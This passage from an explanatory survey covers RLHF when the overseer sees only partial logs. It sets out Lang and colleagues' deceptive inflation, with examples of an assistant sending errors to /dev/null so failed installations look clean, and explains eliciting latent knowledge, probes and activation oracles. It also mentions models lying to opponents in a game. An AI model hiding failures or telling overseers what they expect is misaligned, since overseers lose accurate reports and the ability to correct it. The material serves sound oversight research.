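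Ordinary RLHF assumes that she saw the whole attempt, so it credits her opinion of the log to whatever really happened. If $o(\tau)$ is the log that $\tau$ always produces, the fitted return function is

$$G_{\text{obs}}(\tau) = \hat G\big(o(\tau)\big).$$

Training then searches for the policy with the highest average $G_{\text{obs}}$, which Lang and colleagues write as $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$, but the company wanted the policy with the highest average true return, $J(\pi)$.

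Suppose the engineer values a working installation at 5 and a failed one at 0. A working installation produces a clean log, and a failed one produces an error message unless the assistant has sent its error messages to `/dev/null`, which discards them. When she sees a clean log, she is 90% sure that the software works.

| What happened | Log | True return | Return that RLHF infers |
|---|---|---|---|
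| Installation works | Clean | 5 | 4.5 |
| Installation fails, error hidden | Clean | 0 | 4.5 |
| Installation fails, error shown | Error | 0 | 0 |

With $\beta = 1$, she prefers the clean log to the error about 99% of the time, and hiding an error gains the assistant 4.5. Once it hides all its errors, it scores 4.5 whether or not the software works, so it has nothing to gain from installing the software properly.

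Her 90% may have been accurate when training began, but it goes out of date because training changes the assistant. If she knew that the assistant now hid every error and that only 20% of its installations worked, she would value a clean log at 1, which is the correct average. Lang and colleagues show that $J_{\text{obs}}$ and $J$ are always equal for an overseer who knows the exact policy and reasons perfectly about it, but they consider this unrealistic.

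### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

For each attempt, Lang and colleagues measure how far the engineer's view of the log is above or below the true return:

$$E^+(\tau) = \max\big(0,\, G_{\text{obs}}(\tau) - G(\tau)\big), \qquad E^-(\tau) = \max\big(0,\, G(\tau) - G_{\text{obs}}(\tau)\big).$$

Averaging over a policy's attempts gives

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = J(\pi) + \bar E^+(\pi) - \bar E^-(\pi).$$

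They use these averages to define two failures relative to a reference policy, here the one that is really best.

- *Deceptive inflation* means that the overseer overestimates the new policy's results by more on average, and the new policy looks better to her.
- *Overjustification* means that she underestimates its results by less on average, but its true return is lower.

Lang and colleagues illustrate overjustification with a doctoral student who meets a supervisor for an hour each week. The student could describe last week's work in 15 minutes and use the rest of the hour to plan. If the student spends the whole hour on last week's work, the supervisor is better informed, but there is no time left to plan.

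Their theorem assumes that each course of events always produces the same observations. If a suboptimal policy $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ looks best to the overseer and an optimal policy $\pi^*$ does not, then $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ must exhibit deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. This is because $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ than $\pi^*$ but a lower $J$. By the equation above, $\bar E^+ - \bar E^-$ must then be larger under $\pi_{\text{obs}}$, so its overestimates are larger than those under $\pi^*$, its underestimates are smaller, or both.

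The theorem does not apply when the best policy also looks best, so a partial view does not always cause trouble. "Deceptive" here describes the effect on the overseer's estimates and does not require any intent from the assistant.

Suppose the assistant can work carefully, so that 80% of installations succeed, or hastily, so that 20% do. A careful assistant that shows its errors has a true return of 4 and an apparent return of 3.6. A hasty one that hides its errors has a true return of 1 and an apparent return of 4.5. Switching from the careful assistant to the hasty one raises the overseer's average overestimate from 0 to 3.6, which is deceptive inflation. It also lowers her average underestimate from 0.4 to 0.1, so the hasty assistant meets the definition of overjustification too, even though it has not explained anything. She underestimates it less only because fewer of its installations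 work. The formal definition is therefore broader than the student example suggests.

Studies of real evaluators have found similar problems. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a 2017 experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and sometimes thought the hand had grasped a ball when it was only in front of the ball. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) found that training on judgments from people with limited time or expertise can raise approval without raising correctness.

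### A more suspicious overseer

Making the engineer more sceptical does not necessarily help. In a more detailed example from Lang and colleagues, the assistant installs a graphics driver and can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics cards. The driver is worth 1, a working CUDA adds 10, and a failed attempt subtracts 5, or 6 if the assistant hides the failure. A successful installation always appears in the log, so if nothing about CUDA appears there, the assistant either did not try or failed and hid the error.

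Let $q$ be the probability she gives to a hidden failure when the log shows nothing. The average penalty she assigns to such a log is $6q$, compared with 5 for a visible failure, so hiding failures lowers the penalty whenever $q$ is below $5/6$, or about 83%.

Suspicion above that level can cause overjustification. Suppose CUDA has only a 10% chance of working, so the assistant should stop after installing the driver, for a return of 1. If it stops, the log shows nothing about CUDA, and with $q = 0.9$ she estimates the return as $1 - 0.9 \times 6 = -4.4$. Trying to install CUDA with errors shown has an average return of $-2.5$, which she estimates correctly. Training therefore favours an attempt that will probably fail, because the log will then show that the assistant hid nothing.

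Their other example uses NumPy, a numerical library for Python. The log is empty when the installation succeeds, unless the assistant requests a longer log, which the overseer dislikes. A working NumPy is worth 5 and a failed attempt −1, so if half the attempts succeed, trying adds 2 on average. But if she is 90% sure that an empty log means success, skipping the installation, which also leaves the log empty, looks worth 4.5 to her. If she instead doubts that an empty log means success, the assistant learns to produce the long log.

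Lang and colleagues simulated both tasks with many settings. In the CUDA task, the learned behaviour changed exactly where their calculations predicted. In the NumPy task, it did so in all but four settings.

These examples assume that the overseer is Boltzmann-rational about her expected returns, but real people are not. Lang and colleagues call this assumption optimistic because they expect the problems in practice to be at least as bad.

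### Correcting for a known belief

If the company knows what the engineer believes after reading each log, it can look for a return function that explains her choices given those beliefs. In the installation example, count a visible failure as 0. Her judgments of clean logs then fix only one equation:

$$0.9\,G(\text{working}) + 0.1\,G(\text{hidden failure}) = 4.5.$$

The true values, 5 and 0, satisfy the equation, but so do 4 and 9. An assistant trained on the second pair would break installations deliberately and hide the errors. More comparisons between the same two logs would not help, because they would give the same equation.

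In the general result, her beliefs form a matrix $B$, with a row for each log and a column for each course of events. Her judgments determine $BG$ up to a constant. If $BG' = 0$ for some function $G'$, adding $G'$ to her returns $G$ would not change any of her choices. In the example, $G'$ subtracts 1 from the return for a working installation and adds 9 to the return for a hidden failure, which gives $0.9 \times (-1) + 0.1 \times 9 = 0$.

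A return also has to be a sum of rewards for individual states, so some functions $G'$ are impossible. Let $\Gamma$ be the matrix that turns rewards into returns. Lang and colleagues prove that a return function $\tilde G$ fits the judgments exactly when

$$\tilde G = G + G' + c, \qquad G' \in \ker B \cap \operatorname{im} \Gamma,$$

where $c$ is a constant. The set $\ker B$ contains every change that averages to zero under her belief for each log, and $\operatorname{im} \Gamma$ contains every return function that some reward function can produce. Lang and colleagues call their overlap the *ambiguity*. It vanishes when the only function in both sets is zero, in which case the judgments determine the return function up to a constant. Reward shaping, described earlier, leaves the best policy unchanged, but this ambiguity can change it.

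The company can remove the ambiguity by adding an assumption, such as that hidden and visible failures are equally bad. Then $G(\text{hidden failure}) = 0$ and the equation gives $G(\text{working}) = 5$, which is correct. But suppose the engineer values a hidden failure at −5, because finding the cause takes her a day. She then values a clean log at 4, and the company, still assuming 0 for a hidden failure, infers about 4.4 for a working installation. The assistant would still try to install the software properly, but it would treat hiding an error as no worse than leaving it visible.

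More varied logs can also remove the ambiguity. Suppose some logs include a successful self-test, which the engineer does not value for its own sake but which makes her 99% sure that the software works. Her judgments of those logs give

$$0.99\,G(\text{working}) + 0.01\,G(\text{hidden failure}) = 4.95,$$

and only the true values satisfy both equations.

### Errors in the assumed belief

The company will know her beliefs only approximately. Lang and colleagues prove that if the ambiguity vanishes and the error in the belief matrix is at most a sufficiently small $\rho$, then

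$$\lVert \tilde G - G \rVert \le \rho\, \lVert G \rVert\, Q.$$

The factor $Q$ depends on the belief matrix and the possible returns. It is large when some change in the returns would barely affect the overseer's judgments.

In the self-test example, suppose the self-test makes her 99% sure, but the company thinks it makes her 98% sure. The company then infers values of about 5.1 for a working installation and −0.6 for a hidden failure, which are fairly close to the true values. Now suppose the self-test raises her confidence only from 90% to 91%, and the company thinks it raises it to 92%. The company then infers 4.75 and 2.25. Its error about her confidence is still one percentage point, but it distorts the inferred value of a hidden failure much more because the two kinds of log now leave her almost equally confident.

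Lang and colleagues tested the correction on a simulated overseer whose beliefs and exact choice probabilities they supplied. Each row below is one experiment.

| Task and chance of success | Overseer's view of a silent log | Best action | Learned by ordinary RLHF | Learned with the belief included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% sure of a hidden failure | Install, show errors | Install, hide errors | Install, hide errors |
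| CUDA, 10% | 90% sure of a hidden failure | Stop after the driver | Install, show errors | Stop after the driver |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% sure of success | Install with the short log | Skip the installation | Install with the short log |
| NumPy, 50% | 10% sure of success | Install with the short log | Install with the long log | Install with the short log |

Ordinary RLHF failed in all four experiments, while the version that included the overseer's belief succeeded in three. It failed in the first CUDA experiment because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages. The overseer's judgments therefore cannot be used to tell apart the values of these two outcomes, and a return function that gives a very high value to success with errors suppressed fits the judgments as well as the true one. The second CUDA experiment has the same ambiguity,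 and Lang and colleagues attribute the correct result there to luck. The NumPy task does not have this ambiguity, and the version that included the overseer's belief found the best action both times.

The two NumPy results are therefore the best evidence for the correction, though the company would rarely know a real overseer's beliefs so precisely. Including the belief can even do harm when ambiguity remains. In another example, Lang and colleagues found return functions that fit the judgments but led to worse policies than ordinary RLHF.

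### Limited data and an inexact model of the world

The results so far assume unlimited comparisons. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, study the case where the number of comparisons, $N$, is limited and the learner cannot see the state either. Their learner has an imperfect model of how the world changes and what observations each state produces. It uses this model and Bayes' rule to estimate the state at every step of each recording, then fits a reward function to the comparisons. Errors in the model lead to errors in the estimated states, which lead to errors in the learned reward.

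Leaving out logarithmic factors and some constants, their bound is

$$\text{reward error} \;\lesssim\; \frac{1}{\rho}\sqrt{\frac{d}{N}} \;+\; \frac{T K \varepsilon}{\sqrt{\zeta}} \;+\; R\sqrt{\zeta}.$$

The first term is sampling error, where $d$ is the number of reward parameters. Here $\rho$ measures how strongly a person's choice probabilities respond to a small change in the returns, in the worst case where the two returns are as far apart as possible. The second term comes from the average error $\varepsilon$ in the learner's beliefs over a recording of $T$ steps, where $K$ is the maximum size of the features at each step. The third term comes from regularisation, a correction of strength $\zeta$ that keeps the estimate stable. $R$ is the maximum size of the reward parameters.

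Collecting four times as many comparisons halves the sampling error but does not directly reduce the other two terms. With the $\zeta$ that Zolnouri and Cayci choose, those terms shrink roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so halving them requires beliefs that are roughly four times as accurate. Once the number of comparisons exceeds something of order $1/\varepsilon$, a better model of the world helps more than further comparisons.

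The guarantee also requires that the world forget its past quickly enough, or small errors in the beliefs could build up. Let $\kappa_P$ be the smallest overlap between the possible next states from any two starting states, and $\kappa_\Phi$ the smallest overlap between the observations that any two states produce. The condition is

$$(1 - \kappa_P)(4 - 3\kappa_\Phi) < 1.$$

If $\kappa_\Phi = 0.5$, for example, $\kappa_P$ must exceed 0.6. The release system fails this condition. A rule that skips the refund test stays in place until somebody removes it, so a world with the rule and a world without it share no next states, and $\kappa_P = 0$. Zolnouri and Cayci acknowledge that their condition can be too strict for nearly deterministic worlds, so the method might still work there without the guarantee.

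In this analysis, only the learner's beliefs are inexact. Zolnouri and Cayci assume that the comparisons reflect the returns a person would expect with correct beliefs, so their bound does not cover an overseer with a blind spot. Even unlimited comparisons would not correct a mistaken model of the overseer's beliefs. If the engineer is only 60% sure that a clean log means success, she values a clean log at 3. A company that assumes she is 90% sure, and that all failures are worth 0, infers that a working installation is worth 3.3 instead of 5.

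### Features instead of full histories

Nobody reading a log assigns a probability to every possible course of events on a server. Lang and Forré therefore describe an overseer's belief with a list of *features*, such as whether a program works and whether it has a security vulnerability. Let $\lambda_k(\tau)$ be the strength of feature $k$ in what really happened, $e_k(o)$ the strength the overseer believes it has, and $R_k$ how much she likes it. Then

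$$G(\tau) = \sum_k \lambda_k(\tau)\, R_k, \qquad \hat G(o) = \sum_k e_k(o)\, R_k.$$

This also covers facts that the overseer can see but does not recognise. For example, she may have a whole mathematical proof in front of her and still be wrong about whether it is correct.

A *human belief model* consists of the features, the true strengths, the believed strengths and the set of values of $R$ that the analyst considers possible. Lang and Forré assume for simplicity that the overseer can give each observation a numerical score. They call the model *complete* if every $R$ that fits her scores gives the same returns. One sufficient condition is that the true features of every possible outcome are a weighted sum of the features she believed were present in the examples she scored.

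Suppose the engineer scores two programs. Program X works but has a vulnerability that she misses, and she gives it 3. The company can infer that working code is worth 3, but it can't infer anything about vulnerabilities, because her score fits a value of +10 for a vulnerability as well as −10. Program Y also works, but its vulnerability is obvious, and she gives it −7. The company can now infer that a vulnerability is worth −10 and that X should have scored −7 too. Lang and Forré give a similar example with five pieces of code and four features.

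The overseer therefore doesn't have to notice every vulnerability, as long as she sometimes notices one and the company knows when she does. In the release dataset, the 950 refund failures that appeared on the engineer's page correspond to program Y. The method also assumes that she would mind the vulnerability in X as much as the one in Y once she knew about it.

Prior knowledge can replace some of the examples. In another case from Lang and Forré, a child's scores for four stories are enough to determine how much she likes rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. If the analyst already knows that children who like scariness dislike moral lessons to the same degree, scores for three of the stories are enough.

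### Models that cover the true one

A company will not know exactly which features the engineer has in mind, but Lang and Forré show that it can use a different model that *covers* the true one. For every set of values the true model allows, a covering model can produce both the same true returns and the same overseer scores. If it is also complete, any values in it that fit her scores give the correct returns.

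A more flexible model is more likely to cover the true one but may also leave more ambiguity. Lang and Forré illustrate this with a robot hand and a button on a two-by-two grid. The overseer wants the hand to press the button. She watches from below, so she cannot tell an arrangement from its vertical mirror image, but she does not care which of the two she is seeing.

A covering model can list all 16 arrangements of hand and button separately if it requires mirrored and rotated arrangements to have equal rewards. If it also assumes that only pressing can earn a reward, the model is complete. Without the equal-reward requirement, it would be incomplete, because an analyst could add 1 to the reward for pressing in one arrangement and subtract 1 in its mirror image without changing the overseer's scores. The two changes cancel out in everything she sees.

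### A proposal using foundation models

Lang and Forré suggest building a covering model from a *foundation model*, a large model trained on broad data, such as those behind chatbots. Such a model internally converts each input into a long list of numbers called a *representation*. Earlier research suggests simple weighted sums of these numbers can often recover human concepts. If that holds for everything the overseer cares about, the company does not have to list her features itself.

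The proposal has four steps.

1. Use a capable foundation model to represent the full record of each attempt. These numbers stand for what really happened.
2. Use an adapted version of the model to represent what the overseer saw, with her understanding of it.
3. Find weights that turn the numbers from step 2 into her scores.
4. Apply the same weights to the numbers from step 1 to estimate the true return of each attempt.

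In the installation example, the company would fit the weights to representations of the logs the engineer read, then apply them to full records that include the suppressed errors. If the weights reflect her dislike of failed installations, the estimated return should fall when the full record shows one.

The second step is the hardest, and Lang and Forré call it the most speculative part of the proposal. When the overseer lacks information that a more capable model could not infer either, they suggest giving the unmodified model only what she saw. The method is then close to ordinary RLHF, except that the return function learns from her view instead of the full record. The model's representation of a clean log would still have to match her 90% confidence. If the model represents a clean log as near-certain success, the fitted weights will be wrong.

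When the model understands the same material better than the engineer does, it needs to set that advantage aside. Lang and Forré suggest asking it to think like a typical human evaluator, training it further to do so, or using an earlier version from its own training in the hope that it has similar blind spots. But an earlier version's weaknesses may be quite different from a person's. Even if it understands code poorly, it may not miss the same vulnerabilities as the engineer.

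Lang and Forré have not tested any of this, and their theory does not yet address models that cover the true one only approximately. It is also unclear whether asking a model to think like a person changes its internal representations or only its answers. They cite studies in which a model's internal numbers indicated that a statement the model had asserted was false. But they also cite a model trained to predict people's choices in experiments, whose representations could be used to predict brain activity in people doing the same task.

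## Language models as models of what the overseer knows

Lang and Forré's proposal needs one model to represent both what happened on the server and what the engineer would conclude from her log. A language model might represent both, since it has learned from a great deal of writing by and about people. The company could ask it "Do refunds work in this version?" and "Does the engineer think they do?" But a model trained on people's answers to the first question may respond to it with what the engineer thinks.

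### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Its main part is a *predictor*, which takes the camera's video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI runs many sequences through the predictor and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to a person. But a video can also look good because somebody has swapped the diamond for a fake or put a screen in front of the camera. If the predictor correctly predicts that the camera will show a diamond after a theft, its calculations must somehow reflect the fake or the screen. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report such facts.

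The obvious approach is to add a *reporter*, a second output that receives the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions like "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People train it on scenes simple enough that they are sure of the answer, and hope it also answers correctly in scenes they cannot judge.

Let $v$ be the video and the actions, $z$ the predictor's internal state and $q$ a question. Training could produce either of two reporters. The *direct translator*, $D(z,q)$, finds the part of $z$ that concerns the diamond and puts it into words. The *human simulator*, $H(v,q)$, works out what a person would conclude from the video. The training label $y$ is a person's answer, so $y = H(v,q)$. If the person is right and the predictor has understood the scene, then $y = D(z,q)$ as well, and

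$$\ell\big(D(z,q),\,y\big) = \ell\big(H(v,q),\,y\big)$$

for any loss $\ell$ that depends only on the answer. More examples of this kind add the same amount to both sides. The two reporters part only when the video misleads people, and there the human simulator says the diamond is safe.

When the labels contain predictable mistakes, training favours the human simulator, just as it favoured the model that could predict the engineer's 50 mistaken approvals. Christiano and colleagues mostly set such mistakes aside, because the problem exists even without them.

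### Proposed remedies

Christiano and colleagues test ideas by playing a game. A "builder" proposes a training method, and a "breaker" describes a possible case in which the method would produce a bad reporter. The case can be unlikely, because the goal is a method that still works if AI systems become much more capable than people. A counterexample therefore shows only that a method isn't guaranteed to work, not that it would fail on a particular model.

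One remedy is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label the video herself. Suppose the camera's software has 100 flaws that a person could think of. The operator exploits flaw 9, while an observer checks flaws 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. The operator labels the diamond as gone, so training penalises a reporter that simulates the observer.

The counterexample is a reporter that simulates a better observer who checks all 100 flaws. It matches the operator's labels as well as a direct translator does, but it misses an attack based on physics that nobody understands. Using AI assistants to teach people more physics may not be enough, because training an assistant to explain everything the predictor has learned could take far more computation than training the predictor did.

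Another remedy is to penalise a reporter for relying on results that the predictor calculates late. A human simulator needs the predicted video, which the predictor produces last, while a direct translator can stop at an earlier result about the diamond. This remedy can fail if a robber tampers with the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. After the tampering, the predictor can establish that people will believe the diamond is safe before it works out whether he steals it. A reporter that answers "safe" as soon as it finds *either* that the diamond is safe *or* that people will think so therefore finishes before a direct translator, and is wrong if he steals the diamond.

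In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, which had published the report, offered prizes for better ideas. According to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, worth \$274,000 in total. One winning idea was to penalise reporters whose answers jump when the world changes only slightly. Suppose that in a series of robberies the robber puts up his screen faster each time, until it goes up between two frames of the video. The human simulator's answer then switches abruptly from "gone" to "safe", while the direct translator's does not. The penalty fails if the predictor's own internal state jumps, for example because it stores facts as sentences and a theft adds the word "not".

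Several winners proposed rewarding the reporter when its answers help a second AI with a task such as reconstructing the predictor's internal state. A human simulator leaves out the hidden theft, so its answers should help less. But a reporter could encode the missing information in its choice of words, or in answers that nobody can check. The prizes went to proposals that survived the counterexamples already listed, and Alignment Research Center then gave a new one for each family of winners.

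### A reporter that reasons on its own

The name "human simulator" suggests a model that aims to please the people judging it. Another possible explanation is that the reporter reasons from the video because this may be easier to learn than translating the internal state of a large and unfamiliar predictor. Such a reporter could be trying to answer correctly and still fail on hard questions, because it was trained only on questions that people can answer.

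The two kinds of failure lead to different answers in the release page example. Suppose the page marks the refund test as skipped, the engineer wrongly takes this to mean that refunds are unaffected, and the full log contains a failure. When asked whether refunds work, a human simulator answers yes, as the engineer would. A reporter that does its own reasoning from the page answers that it can't tell, because the test did not run. A direct translator attached to a model that has processed the full log answers no.

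All three would give the same answers on easy versions, so the argument about the training loss applies on either reading. However, the two readings call for different remedies. Rewarding honesty might discourage a model from telling people what they expect to hear, but it would not fix a reporter that never uses the predictor.

### Flagging where the answers differ

A human simulator is useful to a company that knows it has one. The company could ask a model to predict the engineer's answer from her page, then to give its own answer from the full log, and flag any version where the two answers differ as a possible blind spot.

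Her actual decision helps to interpret a flag. If the model predicted from her page that she would approve the version, and she did, but the model's own answer is that refunds are broken, she probably didn't know. If the model predicted that she would hold the version but she approved it, she may have made a mistake or heard something from a colleague.

To do this, the model needs to know what her page showed and how she interprets it, and its own answer must not be a copy of hers. Its prediction of her answer and its own answer must both be accurate. Suppose she is wrong about 50 of 1,000 versions, and the model predicts her answer correctly 90% of the time and is right itself 95% of the time, with independent errors. It flags 43 of the 50, but also 133 of the other 950, so only about a quarter of its flags are correct. If both accuracies are 99%, it flags 49 of the 50 and about 19 others.

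The company can't establish this accuracy by checking easy cases. In the release dataset, 950 refund failures appeared on her page, and a model that simulates her for both questions answers both correctly in all 950 cases. On the 50 hidden failures, it answers "refunds work" to both questions and raises no flag. The company would also see no flag if she had no blind spots. Experiments in which strong models outperformed their weak teachers offer some hope that training on imperfect labels brings out a model's own answer, but they don't show which kind of reporter a given model has become.

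### Tests of who knows what

Psychologists use the *false-belief task* to study whether children can track what other people know. A character puts an object in one place and leaves, someone else moves it, and the child has to say where the character will look. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts how this became a test for AI. Michal Kosinski tested models on 40 new stories, which they could not have memorised, written by an assistant who did not know his hypothesis. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. Tomer Ullman then changed small details in such stories. In one standard story, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate", and the character believes the label. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the character could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still answered that she believed it contained chocolate.

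Later tests are designed to rule out such shortcuts. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) gave 41 openly available models 192 short passages written for this purpose in an earlier study. The passages varied in which place was mentioned first, which was mentioned last, and whether the character saw the move. Only 14 models were reliably sensitive to what the character had seen. The best model scored 74.5%, compared with about 82.7% for people and 50% for guessing.

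Both people and models were also more likely to attribute a false belief to a character when the passage ended with what she "thinks" than when it ended with where she looks. A company may therefore get a slightly different answer if it asks what the engineer "thinks" than if it asks what she will click.

These models were fairly small and had to complete a sentence without first reasoning in writing. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) tested models that reason before answering and reported close to perfect scores on standard stories about lies, jokes and misunderstandings. These scores alone are weak evidence because the standard stories are well known.

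*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) has the model act on what others know, which makes memorised stories less useful. The model plays a text game in which characters walk in and out of a room while objects move between containers. One character will have to name what is in a container, and a right answer earns that character's team a point. Before that, the model can tell somebody something, ask somebody a question, or pass. Telling or asking loses half a point, and passing loses nothing. The model should tell a teammate who missed a switch what the container holds, and pass if the teammate already knows. Always choosing the same action scores 50%.

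Ackerman tested 28 models, along with ten people to check that the game was playable. When models had to act without reasoning first, those older than GPT-5 did no better than chance, while the most recent ones matched the people at tracking what others knew. Extra changes in who knew what lowered the models' scores, but extra irrelevant events had no consistent effect. This suggests the models were tracking the characters' knowledge and were not just confused by longer stories.

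Without reasoning first, no model did notably better than chance at recognising its own ignorance. A model that had left the room before the last switch should have asked a teammate, but often didn't. With reasoning, the best models were nearly perfect at everything. The weakness still matters for flagging, because a model that doesn't notice its log is out of date will contradict the engineer with a wrong answer. The models that reasoned also sometimes gave up half a point to lie to an opponent, so being able to track what somebody can't see does not make a model's reports trustworthy.

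### Belief and reality inside the model

A model's answers can mislead, so researchers also look at its *activations*, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Many use a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to predict some fact from the activations. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) cites earlier work showing that probes can recover what a character in a story believes, and that changing the corresponding activations changes the model's answers.

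Their own experiments examine how a model keeps a character's belief separate from the facts. In one kind of story, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only Anna paint it. The model has to say what colour Carol thinks the cup is. Each story mentions both colours, and their order varies, so the model can't rely on copying the only colour mentioned or repeating the last one. Three models with about 3 billion parameters failed or gave answers that depended on the order, while three with about 7 billion succeeded in either order.

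The researchers then copied small parts of the activations from one story into another. Replacing the part that held the colour changed the answer about reality as much as the answer about the character's belief, so that part did not record whether the colour was the real one or the one the character believed. A different part, active where the question is asked, determined whether the model answered with the belief or the fact. A probe that finds "refunds work" in a model's activations might therefore be detecting the engineer's belief, the model's own conclusion, or a representation used for both.

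The stories were short and used few templates. The text also stated the true colour in the experiments that compared belief with reality. On the evening of the hidden failure, no sentence states that refunds are broken, so the model has to infer this from the log.

Mallen and others built a closer test of ELK in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023). Using 12 datasets, they trained models to make systematic errors when "Bob" appeared in the prompt and to answer correctly when "Alice" did. They could then train a probe on Alice's prompts and test it on Bob's. The truth and the model's output are the same on Alice's prompts, so the training data do not determine which of them the probe learns to report, the same ambiguity that affects the ELK reporter.

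The probes' outputs mostly matched the truth. A probe's score was the chance that it ranked a random true statement above a random false one. The best method recovered 89% of the difference in score between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those in its training data. For example, if the score were 0.90 for Alice and 0.40 for Bob, recovering 89% would raise Bob's to about 0.85.

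This result is encouraging because the probe could have learned to track the output but usually didn't. However, the researchers had introduced the errors deliberately and tied them to a single name. An overseer's errors have no such marker, and a model may have learned them along with everything else about the subject.

Two later projects change the model's training instead. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona within the model to report the model's knowledge. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a model on judgments from better and worse evaluators, labelled by quality, and then prompts it for answers that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. The training data contains no judgments from an ideal evaluator, so the model has to extrapolate. Its answers might be true, or they might only satisfy a more careful person, like the observer who checks all 100 flaws.

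### Decoders that answer questions

Whereas a probe answers one fixed question, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models in *Activation Oracles* to answer any question about another model's activations. They insert the activations at placeholder positions in the prompt of a copy of the model, then add a question in ordinary words. The roughly one million training examples included questions about a chatbot's hidden instructions, yes-or-no questions such as whether a statement is true, and predictions of nearby words.

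One test used models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. In another test, the researchers themselves trained models on facts about fictional people, then gave the oracle activations from a prompt containing only a person's name. The oracle got about 14% of the facts right for the open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. These facts were not in the prompt, so the oracle must have recovered at least some of them from the activations.

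An activation oracle is a reporter in the ELK sense, trained on questions whose answers people already knew. Finding a secret word shows that it can report information missing from a model's output, but not that it would give the right answer where the people who labelled its data are wrong. It could read the log out of the activations and then draw the same conclusions from it as the engineer would. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that the questions in some tests of such decoders could be answered from the original text alone.

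Karvonen and colleagues say that their oracle often guesses wrongly and answers even when its confidence is low. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that the answers don't indicate how certain the oracle is, which matters because a flagging system needs a way to determine which disagreements to take seriously. An oracle's failure to mention a concept is also weak evidence that the concept is absent. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between a concept being present in the activations and an oracle being able to put it into words.

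*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that uses no human answers as labels, so there are no labelling mistakes to copy. One model turns an activation into text, a second turns the text back into an activation, and training rewards the pair for getting close to the original. The method is much like the 2022 proposal to reward a reporter for helping another AI reconstruct the predictor's state, and the same counterexample applies in principle, since the text could carry information in ways that a human reader would miss. The paper reports that the explanations read as plausible and, by its measures, become more informative during training. But an explanation can seem plausible to the engineer and still be wrong, especially if it agrees with what she already believes.

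### Giving the overseer the model's knowledge

*Imitative generalisation* is meant to teach people what a model has learned, so that they can answer hard questions themselves. Beth Barnes describes the idea, based on work with Paul Christiano, in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*. Suppose people who can't tell dog breeds apart have labelled photos in which every husky stands on snow. They need to label new photos, some of which show huskies on grass. A network trained on the labelled photos may learn that white pixels at the bottom mean "husky".

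Instead of training a network to label the photos directly, the method searches for written instructions, $z$, that would help people label them. With $D$ the labelled photos, it chooses

$$z^* = \arg\max_z \Big[\log P_H(z) + \sum_{(x,y)\in D} \log P_H(y \mid x, z)\Big].$$

The first term measures how plausible people find the instructions. The second measures how likely people are to label each photo correctly when they follow the instructions. Asking people about every possible $z$ would take too long, so models learn to imitate both kinds of judgment. People then use $z^*$ to label some of the new photos, and a final model learns from these examples to label the rest.

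"Huskies are large, fluffy dogs that look like wolves" and "huskies are pictures with white at the bottom" fit the first set equally well. If people find the description of dogs 200 times as plausible, the odds favor it by 200 to 1. In the release case, the search might produce the instruction "a green mark can mean that the system skipped the test, so check the configuration rules". The engineer could then find the hidden failures herself, and her labels would no longer contain that blind spot.

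This is still a research proposal, and much of it is unsolved. Searching among possible long texts is difficult because small changes do not improve a text smoothly. The text may be too long to read, although AI assistants might help. Worse, some knowledge, such as what a network has learned about how proteins fold, may not fit into words at a reasonable length.

Barnes suggests that $z$ could instead be a neural network with notes explaining what its parts detect. A blind person could label dogs if the network detected floppy ears and fluffy coats. But the notes have to be true, and a snow detector with the note "husky" would fit the first set of photos just as well. If people understand the network well enough, they might notice that this detector ignores ears and tails, and reject the note as implausible.

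Christiano and colleagues raise a further objection that holds even if the search works perfectly. The best way to predict the vault's video may not involve anything people would recognise as a diamond or a robber. People who adopted it could predict every frame without being able to say whether the diamond was still there. Similarly, the engineer might receive instructions that are enough to predict every line of the log but never mention refunds.

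## Collecting data that separates ignorance from preference

An earlier calculation put the probability that the engineer wants speed at 0.51 after she approved a version with broken refunds. Another evening with a green page would barely change that figure, because she would probably approve the version whatever her goal was. To learn more, the company has to create a situation in which the remaining explanations predict different actions.

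Suppose it shows her the failed test. She now holds the version with probability 0.9 if she wants safety and 0.1 if she wants speed. If she holds it,

$$P(\text{safety} \mid \text{hold}) = \frac{0.49 \times 0.9}{0.49 \times 0.9 + 0.51 \times 0.1} \approx 0.90.$$

A second, independent hold raises this to about 0.99. If she approves the first time instead, the probability that she prefers speed is about 0.90. A hold also raises the probability that she thought the test had passed on the original evening from 0.97 to 0.99, because somebody who wants safety would rarely approve a known failure.

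*Expected information gain* measures how well a situation separates the explanations. With $g$ for her goal, $a$ for her action and $H$ for uncertainty in bits, it is

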